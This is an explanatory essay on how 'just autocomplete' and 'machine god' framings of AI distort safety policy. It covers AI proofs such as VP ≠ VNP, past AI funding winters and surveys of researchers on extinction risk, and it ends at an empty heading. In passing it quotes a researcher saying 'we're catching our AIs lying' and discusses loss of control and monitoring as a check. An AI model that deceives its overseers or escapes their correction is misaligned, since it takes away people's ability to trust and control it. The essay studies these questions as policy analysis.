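# How Polarized Public Framings of AI Capability Distort Safety Policy Debates

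## The two framings of AI capability, and how they could distort policy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people need thought, such as translating a contract or proving a theorem. Public debate about AI tends to rely on two framings, which are ways of describing something that emphasize some of its features and suggest what to do about it. The deflationary framing describes a system such as ChatGPT as "just autocomplete", a text predictor that understands nothing and can do far less than it seems to. This suggests doing little. The inflationary framing describes AI as a machine god, already all-powerful or about to become so, that will save humanity or destroy it. This suggests either taking drastic measures or not interfering.

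People on several sides think that a wrong view of what AI can do leads to bad safety policy, meaning bad rules for preventing serious harm from AI. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly says that belief in an approaching "singularity", a point beyond which machines change everything, has already shaped government policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, fears the opposite mistake. He writes that societies that dismiss the technology end up in "states of reactivity or passivity" as it advances. Both claims are about cause and effect, so evidence can help test them, but it helps to know first what each view gets right.

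### Parrots and autocomplete

The term "autocomplete" comes from phones and search boxes, which suggest the next word as a person types. Comparing a chatbot to autocomplete is partly accurate, since both rank possible next words by probability.

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to describe language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They called such a model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", one that works "without any reference to meaning". They argued that people who talk to each other share common ground, have intentions and keep track of what the listener knows, but a model's training data contain only the words, so readers supply any meaning they find in its output.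 They also distrusted high test scores, because researchers who edited the tests had shown that models were exploiting accidental clues in the questions.

The paper warned that fluent text from a system without accountability could spread stereotypes and abuse, and that readers would trust it too much. People who repeat the phrase often forget this warning. The phrase came to be used independently of the paper in public and classroom debate, which Bender, Costello and colleagues later discussed in an interview article. Bender's position has changed little. A March 2026 op-ed with the sociologist Alex Hanna, listed on Bender's *Media* page, has an Italian title that translates as "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so".

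### How a language model is trained

A language model begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. Developers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the function returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program then computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the function gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 1.39 at p = 0.25, about 0.69 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 1. The program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, makes those changes and repeats the process on the next stretch, through trillions of tokens.

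"It predicts the next word" correctly describes this stage, but more training follows. Developers first show the model examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can score attempts by checking the answer or running the code. The model is now being trained to produce whatever works, which may be something no human writer would have put next. When in use, many systems also work through problems at length in writing before they answer, and use tools such as search engines.

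The finished system still emits one token at a time, but this reveals little about what it can do, just as typing one letter at a time reveals little about a novelist's work. Even the first stage of training requires more than the word "prediction" suggests. For example, no archive contains every product of two four-digit numbers, so a function that reliably gives high probability to the right digits after text such as "4,817 × 3,926 =" must in some form be multiplying. The training objective determines which predictions earn a lower penalty, but not what the function has to compute to make them.

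A recent proof shows how far this can go. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released another later that day. The conjecture dates from the late 1970s and concerns two similar sums, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a square with n rows, each is a sum of n! products (1 × 2 × … × n of them), too many to compute one by one unless n is small. The minus signs in the determinant let terms cancel, which allows a shortcut whose number of steps grows only as a polynomial in n. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

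Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes for the blog Computational Complexity, described Anthropic's proof in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof shows that computing the permanent by additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c. No polynomial number of steps is enough, because any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k·log n for any k.

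Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported in the Chinese newspaper article *Two AI companies publish proofs of "VP ≠ VNP" on the same day* that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zhang also reported that Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. No training text contained the proof, because nobody had one. The worry about accidental clues does not apply here either, because Lean checks whether each step is valid, regardless of how fluent the argument sounds.

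The proof does not show that the model grasps what a matrix is, so a defender of the parrot framing may still be right that it doesn't. But safety policy has to deal with what systems can do, and the inference from "no understanding" to "no hard intellectual work" has failed. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch made this point as a joke in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), writing that AI, unlike most mathematicians, is "merely combining known ideas and writing up the proofs badly".

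### What the inflationary framing adds

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" in 2023. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes the line as an example of writing in which technology dissolves every fault of human institutions. Alexander Wissner-Gross opened *Welcome to February 16, 2026* (2026), an issue of the daily newsletter The Innermost Loop, with "The Singularity is now doing original physics." RDCO's *Welcome to April 27, 2026* (2026) described the Singularity as "the weather now, not the forecast". People who see AI as a destroyer use slogans too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task.

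The physics result was real. OpenAI had used its model GPT-5.2 Pro to conjecture a formula for how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off one another, and a version of the model then spent 12 hours producing a formal proof. The word "Singularity" further implies that success on one hard problem carries over to all the others, that skill turns quickly into power over the world, that improvement feeds on itself without stopping, and that people will be unable to correct the result. Each of these claims could be true, but the gluon result doesn't establish any of them.

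Specialists disagree about whether AI's success on some famous problems will carry over to others. By December 2026, AI had helped settle so many that newcomers were asking Fortnow about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow's advice in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) was "don't hold your breath". Aaronson, looking at the same results, would not rule out a proof within a week or a year: "Who the hell knows?" Since two specialists who know the evidence well differ this much, outsiders who are confident in either direction are guessing.

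Announcements also overstate results. When OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published text claimed less than the announcement had suggested. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of signs of superintelligence, included AI agents' discovery of a supposedly unknown archaeological site in Mexico until a correction in November 2026. A 2025 paper, which the agents had missed, had already mapped the site.

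Self-feeding improvement is the hardest claim to judge. Even researchers who take superintelligence seriously disagree about what form it would take. In a position paper summarized in Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, fourteen Google DeepMind researchers define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. They expect a cascade of breakthroughs instead of one explosive leap.

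The best case for the inflationary side is that cautious forecasts about AI have done poorly of late. In January 2026 Gasarch thought that the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions, would take another 10 to 20 years to resolve. It was resolved within the year. (A later section covers the general record of AI forecasts.) Also, if a loss of control is possible, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes, then waiting for present evidence to demonstrate it would be a poor plan. But anyone who argues this way needs an argument about the future, with its own premises and uncertainty, and a list of recent AI successes doesn't provide one.

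### True examples on both sides

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a good corrective to both framings. The paper, from Google, describes a test of 544 questions, nearly all of which would take a person a minute or two. One shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The paper also estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

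Compounding errors explain the drop. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16 is about 0.61). The models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Still, even with a small error rate, the chance of a mistake rises quickly as a job requires more correct steps. A system's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, is separate from how reliably it does it.

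Both framings can draw on accurate quotations from Kelly and colleagues. Someone who wants to play down AI capability can cite the mug example, or the roughly 8% of wrong answers in which a model gave the familiar solution to a familiar puzzle although a key detail had changed, as a model that merely parrots would. Someone who wants to play it up can cite the finding that each of the five leading models could get at least one answer right in every family of questions.

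Models also fail more often on the test than in ordinary use, because a question was included only if some model had failed it. Individuals working without tools scored 90.8% on the original questions. In the larger pool from which Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on vision, the reverse of the models' order.

A description of AI in late 2026 has to account for both major research results and simple mistakes. The best systems occasionally miscount crockery, but AI systems have also settled conjectures that stood for decades. They supplied the main ideas for the fastest possible kind of algorithm for connecting a network at the lowest cost. Three computer scientists quoted by Aaronson say this took "minimal human intellectual intervention".

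### Strong or weak, safe or dangerous

How capable AI is and how dangerous it is are separate questions, and serious people have held all four combinations of high and low answers. Much confusion comes from treating them as one scale, with hype at one end and dismissal at the other.

| | Safe, or manageable by ordinary means | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | LeCun, on the language models of 2024 | Bender, Gebru and colleagues: no understanding, and harm already |
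| **Strong** | Andreessen: a cure for most ills. Narayanan and Kapoor: powerful, slow to spread, controllable | Kokotajlo; Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence that people may fail to control |

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the models of the time were less intelligent than a cat and that fears of AI threatening humanity were nonsense. Bender, Gebru and colleagues share some of his low opinion of the systems but take no comfort from it, since a weak system can still do a lot of damage if a bank or a court relies on it.

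Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is at the opposite end of the debate from LeCun. "We're catching our AIs lying", he told the New York Times in an interview that Prospect quotes. That position alone does not make him a promoter of the inflationary framing, because he and his co-authors make dated forecasts and then check them. They graded *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast progress, and found that progress in 2025 had run at nearly 65% of the pace they had predicted, as The Innermost Loop reported.

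The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the position that fits the usual debate worst. In April 2025 they published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, not to dismiss it. They accept that AI capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that capability turns into power by itself. New methods have to become products, and then firms and hospitals have to rebuild their routines around them, which took decades for past technologies. Electric dynamos produced little visible gain in productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line.

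Where errors can kill, the need for reliability slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but was no help in practice.

The two sides favour different policies because they would break the chain from capability to power to loss of control at different points. Researchers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means giving systems goals that match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit systems' power through audits, monitoring, minimal access rights and automatic cut-offs. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence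 would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Critics dispute the essay's premise. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true". Clark says that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan has since accepted a similar condition. In the outline of his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This rightly focuses the disagreement on whether a sudden jump is coming and how much to spend now in case it does.

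Even so, a reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell predicts that the label "AI as normal technology" will lead to "constructive misinterpretation", since many readers will ask how anyone can call AI normal. If people repeat the label without the careful argument behind it, it can become a slogan for playing down AI.

### Four routes to distortion

Distortion is a shift in beliefs, attention or policy that a description causes and the evidence does not justify. A senator who hears "everyone dies", reads the research and comes to favour stricter testing for good reasons has changed position without distortion. It is also not distortion if a senator already thought chatbots were toys before hearing them called "parrots", because the description did not cause the mistake.

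It is harder to say what the evidence justifies about the future than about the present. The useful standard for forecasts is calibration, the match between stated confidence and outcomes. About 70% of the things a calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. Aaronson had put the chance that P differs from NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% after AI refuted a related hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. Nobody can judge calibration from that single estimate, but it becomes possible with a hundred such estimates and their outcomes.

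The two framings can distort policy most directly by giving people false beliefs about what AI systems can do. Anyone who takes "it only repeats its training text" literally will conclude that a model cannot find an unpublished software flaw, while someone who takes "superhuman" literally may trust a model to count the tablets in a photograph without checking the result. Researchers can test for this effect by randomly assigning people different descriptions and comparing what they then believe.

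Public framings can shift attention even when beliefs stay accurate, and a legislature has only so many hearing days. According to the distraction hypothesis, which later experiments tested, talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from harms AI causes today. Describing language models as parrots could likewise draw concern away from loss of control. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a similar argument about their own field in 2021, complaining that work on beating language tests took effort away from assembling carefully chosen data. Their complaint rests on an assumption that should be tested, that attention is scarce and more of it for one subject means less for another.

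Polarized framings could also lead to laws designed for the wrong kind of system. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. A statute written for a chatbot that only talks will miss systems that act through tools, while one written for a superintelligence may impose costs on ordinary software and do little for the people whom ordinary software harms. But of the ways framing could distort policy, this is the hardest to demonstrate. Lobbyists, budgets and recent scandals also shape bills, and legislators may have made their decision before anyone used a vivid phrase in a hearing.

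A framing can also damage the credibility of the person who uses it. Listeners who catch a speaker exaggerating may discount the next claim, even if it is correct. Anyone who warns a legislature about AI runs this risk, as did the people who issued the warnings of September 2026. People who dismiss a possibility may lose credibility in the same way if it happens. Aaronson expected some people to keep denying that AI could have proved VP ≠ VNP, regardless of what Lean certified, and said he would stop arguing with "the flat-earthers". If experts stop answering part of the public, those people will hear about the next result from someone else.

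## What past booms and winters in AI funding show

The usual evidence that exaggeration damages credibility comes from AI's past. In the familiar story, researchers promised too much, sponsors lost patience and the field entered an AI winter, a period of sharply reduced funding and interest. The story rests mainly on four episodes between 1954 and the early 1990s. These episodes also include the best-known expert dismissals of AI, and enough time has passed to see how well those dismissals held up.

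### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On January 7, 1954, an operator at IBM's New York headquarters who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University, and *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. It had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings. Each entry had numerical codes that triggered the rules. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *mayor* had the code 110, which made the program look back for a word coded 21, find *gyeneral* and print the two in reverse order. The linguists had chosen the sixty or so Russian sentences themselves.

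IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) called the Georgetown-IBM translation experiment "an unqualified success". Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields in "five, perhaps three years". IBM also cautioned that the "brain" could not think independently, and Dostert said that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get an English one out. Reporters mentioned how small the experiment was, but headlines had less room for such details. The Globe and Mail's headline, one of many listed in *Georgetown-IBM experiment*, was "Electronic translations possible in five years".

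The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over the next decade. In 1964 they paid for a committee of outside experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In its report *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It cited a test in which people reading raw machine output in physics were 21% slower than readers of a human translation and scored 29% lower on comprehension. An Air Force unit paid $36 per thousand words for machine output corrected by people, compared with $33 for human contractors. There was also no shortage of translators, since the government had more available than it had work for.

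Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. Funding was already unsteady. The Air Force, which supplied nearly half of it, cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, raised it to $2 million in 1964 and cut it again to $680,000 in 1965, the year before the report came out. Georgetown's project received nothing after 1963. Hutchins also thinks that much of the Air Force's share probably bought computer equipment, and estimates that about $12–13 million was spent on American translation research.

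The committee was milder than its reputation. It wanted researchers to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", and its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computer-based research on language, more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. Pierce wrote the proposal because people at the Academy feared that the report, read on its own, would end support for this research too. They had reason to worry. Reporting on the verdict in Science, Nelson (1967) thought it might give mechanical translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower", and Hutchins recalls that interest in the subject became "something to keep quiet about". The committee had made a judgement about cost and timing, but by Hutchins's account the public took it to mean that machine translation was hopeless.

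### The perceptron, 1958 to about 1970

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a computer learned in about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Navy planned to spend $100,000 on a first purpose-built machine.

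A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training lowers the weights of the inputs that were on when the perceptron fires wrongly, and raises them when it wrongly fails to fire. Mathematicians proved that this procedure finds correct weights whenever they exist.

A perceptron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ, but for some tasks no suitable weights and threshold exist. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and should fire when exactly one is on. It must not fire when both are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight must exceed θ. The two weights together then exceed 2θ, which is at least θ, so the perceptron wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

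The 1969 book *Perceptrons* came closest to an official verdict on perceptrons, since no government committee ever ruled on them. In it, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved a series of limits on what perceptrons can compute. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output overcomes these limits, but nobody yet had a good general way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that extending the idea to more layers would prove "sterile". Interest faded around 1970, and Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, died in a boating accident in 1971. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, an article by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes a 1983 textbook that dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt had "met with any degree of success".

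AI as a whole did not lack funding, however. Haigh's earlier column in Communications of the ACM, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, describes how the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, generously funded labs at MIT and Stanford in the 1960s. Their leaders favoured a rival approach, programming computers to manipulate symbols by logical rules, and that camp exaggerated at least as much. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1960 that people would have the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Two years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The two still shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975. Since Simon prospered despite such predictions, hype seems a poor explanation for the perceptron's decline.

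### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found an estimate of the work's cost, based on 39 days at £12.60 a day. The council published Lighthill's survey in 1973, with replies from other scientists, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

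Lighthill approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the brain, but he thought the research meant to join them into one science of intelligence had failed. Much of that research was on robots and everyday problem-solving. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that weighs b options at each of d steps has b^d possible sequences to consider. With 30 possible moves at each turn of a game, looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further.

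He also criticized the field's predictions. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing past predictions with performance before believing new ones.

In June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate on the proposition that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. *How to fail and be successful* (Di Tomaso, 2021) describes it as a trial, with Lighthill as the accuser and three experts as defendants: Donald Michie of Edinburgh, Richard Gregory, and John McCarthy of Stanford. In a written reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's scheme left no room for AI's main scientific aim, which was to study problem-solving whether brains or machines do it. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and much of their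 work aimed to reduce it. "Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed", McCarthy wrote, but he then asked whether the field had deserved the criticism. He complained that too many papers announced only that a computer had done something new, without explaining how. He also wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence, some of whom had published predictions with specific dates, would state their hopes "in a more guarded form".

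British confidence in AI collapsed for almost a decade, according to the online overview introducing the papers by Lighthill and colleagues. The extent of Lighthill's responsibility is less clear. Agar shows that the research council gave early direction to the supposedly independent survey, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory there. In 1982 Lighthill still defended the outcome, noting with satisfaction that AI at Edinburgh had done well "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

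### Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

The next boom grew out of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The showpiece was XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to turn customers' orders into detailed configurations. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

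In 1982 Japan started its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum presented this as a threat to American industry and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" in reply. In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress direct military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. Its historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, put the extra spending at $1 billion over ten years. Japan spent more than $400 million. Britain, which had cut AI funding after the Lighthill report, set up the £350 million Alvey programme.

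Several setbacks, rather than a single report, ended this boom. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that companies found they had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which few other firms could afford. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards fast numerical machines. Roland and Shiman write that its leaders "elected simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". Japan's project ended in 1992 with working machines that hardly anybody wanted, and the government offered to give the software away.

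### Does exaggeration bring on winters?

The theory's one successful prediction came in 1984, while funding was still plentiful, when the Yale professor Drew McDermott told a conference panel that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, the autonomous vehicles did not run, the Fifth Generation project failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Haigh thinks events closely followed this scenario. Lighthill's survey also supports the theory, since he explicitly judged the field against its promises.

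Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that people who promoted computer graphics and databases in the same years were also wildly optimistic, and that their fields eventually delivered. Relational databases and expert systems both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and university-linked start-ups sold both. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because ordinary firms could use the product. Exaggeration may have made AI's disappointments more bitter, but people were also disappointed because the technology fell short.

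Exaggeration also helped cause the booms. Early AI laboratories had little to sell, so they depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. If they had made more modest claims, the field might have avoided the winters because it would never have had much funding to lose.

There are other possible causes. In 1973, according to Haigh, Congress barred ARPA from funding research without direct military relevance, because its members feared that the military had too much power over universities. That would have hurt the big AI laboratories whatever their researchers had promised. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to the retreat from Strategic Computing. Limited hardware mattered throughout. The fast memory used in the 1954 translation demonstration held about nine kilobytes, and Lighthill noted that a large computer of the early 1970s could only just manage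 a slow conversation about blocks on a table. With four episodes and at least as many plausible causes, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

Haigh doubts that the AI winter many histories place between 1974 and 1980 happened. The AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books. These figures measure interest, not funding, so cancelled grants could still have hurt the best-known laboratories and researchers in Britain. Haigh does accept the later winter. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s. Even during that winter, South Korea's AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

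### What the sceptics got wrong

ALPAC was right that the machine translations of 1966 were bad. One of its garbled samples came from a company founded by Peter Toma, and Hutchins says the program was probably a forerunner of Systran. The US Air Force adopted Systran in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976. The committee had measured the need for translation by counting existing requests from American scientists and officials, mostly for Russian. It could not count people who would read a rough translation if it were cheap and immediate, and it gave little thought to commerce.

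The committee also quoted Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's translation project and believed that adequate translation would have to wait until a machine could "understand" the text. Translation software has since become useful to millions of people, though no one has settled whether it understands anything. Yngve was also convinced that fully automatic translation would come but said it was "anybody's guess how soon", a view that has held up better.

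Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but their guess about networks with more layers was badly wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with many layers, and today's language models are networks of this kind. Lighthill had written that machine recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, systems based on layered networks that Yann LeCun and colleagues developed at Bell Labs were reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States.

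Lighthill got a good deal right. He admired SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that conversed about blocks, but warned that its methods would not extend to a wider world. Winograd later agreed, and said that the famous dialogue had been carefully scripted. Lighthill looked 25 years ahead in his 1973 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, and declined to speculate beyond 2000, so he can't be faulted for not foreseeing the 2020s.

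His more interesting mistake was to conclude from the failures he saw that programs succeed to the extent that programmers build in detailed human knowledge of the problem. Expert systems put much the same idea into practice, and most companies could not afford to keep the knowledge up to date. The approach that eventually succeeded uses general learning methods, with far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1973. Lighthill and ALPAC described existing systems accurately, but they or their readers had much less basis for treating the limits of those systems as limits on what any machine could do.

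### From research budgets to safety policy

In these episodes, sponsors were deciding whether research was worth its price. None involved a safety law, let alone one that failed because somebody had exaggerated. ALPAC's method was sensible for the sponsors' purpose, since an agency buying translations in 1966 could compare cost and quality and lost little by ignoring what machines might do in 1990. A legislator needs more than a fair test of present performance, because the rules have to suit the systems that exist when they take effect, which may be several years later.

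The four episodes were not independent of one another. Lighthill cited ALPAC's verdict on translation to support his own, and much of the American spending in the 1980s was a response to Japan's. The episodes do include a documented case in which a deflationary framing went further than the evidence, when people turned ALPAC's "not soon, and not at this price" into "never". They are much weaker evidence that inflated talk about AI must end in a backlash, and they provide no basis for estimating how large a backlash against safety policy would be.

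The boom of the 2020s also differs from earlier ones. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended so heavily on its sponsors' enthusiasm: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed very expensive computers, and they had no product with clear commercial potential. The third reason no longer applies, because AI companies now have many paying customers. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is also not a scripted demonstration like SHRDLU's. But a few companies still do most of the leading work, on computers that cost far more than any in the 1960s, so investors could still lose confidence.

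If AI funding collapsed, existing systems would not disappear. XCON needed a staff to keep its rules current, whereas a trained language model is a file that its owner can copy and run as long as someone pays for the electricity. Its knowledge would go out of date, but it could still write software or look for flaws in it. A legislator could therefore infer very little from a fall in AI share prices about what existing systems can do, and the same caution applies to the 2025 claims of a plateau.

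## What AI researchers believe, and how forecasts of AI have scored

In 1973 Lighthill advised people to compare AI researchers' past predictions with results before believing new ones, though his own evidence was little more than letters from scientists. Survey teams now question thousands of researchers at once, and forecasters give dates and probabilities for their predictions. These surveys and forecasts help show whether specialists share either framing of AI, and which framing has been more accurate so far.

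### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. In 2023 it offered to pay about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals to take the survey, and 2,778 responded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the response rate as 15%.

The combined answers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team also asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

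Many of these researchers expected AI to have enormous effects but did not know whether they would be good or bad. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers fit equally poorly with the claim that AI is "just autocomplete" and with the certainty of a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

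AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think forecasts like the 5% median are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that call for closer study. They are better evidence of what researchers believe than of the risk itself. The surveys show that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, which people used to deny.

Wording can change the answers a great deal. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every task, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation, and their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. VentureBeat's headline, *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, used the earlier date, but an equally accurate headline could have put the event in the next century. AI Impacts also found that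 the expected dates had moved one to five decades closer in the fourteen months since the previous survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

The next wave, in December 2024, reached over 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a great open mathematical problem until about 2054. The question's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Unlike a forecast, this policy preference cannot be scored against later events.

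### Who answers

Most people who receive these surveys don't respond. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, contacted 8,000 people who had published machine learning papers, offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, and got 120 participants, or 1.5%. These experts rated the risks lower than American voters did. If worried researchers are more likely to respond, a survey will overstate how worried the field is.

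AI Impacts tried to prevent this and to check for it. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The most useful check was to look separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to be activists, and their median was also 5%.

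Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of disaster, so their lower participation pulled the results the other way. These checks make it unlikely that campaigners produced the 5% figure, but they don't show the views of the 85% of people contacted who did not respond.

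### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

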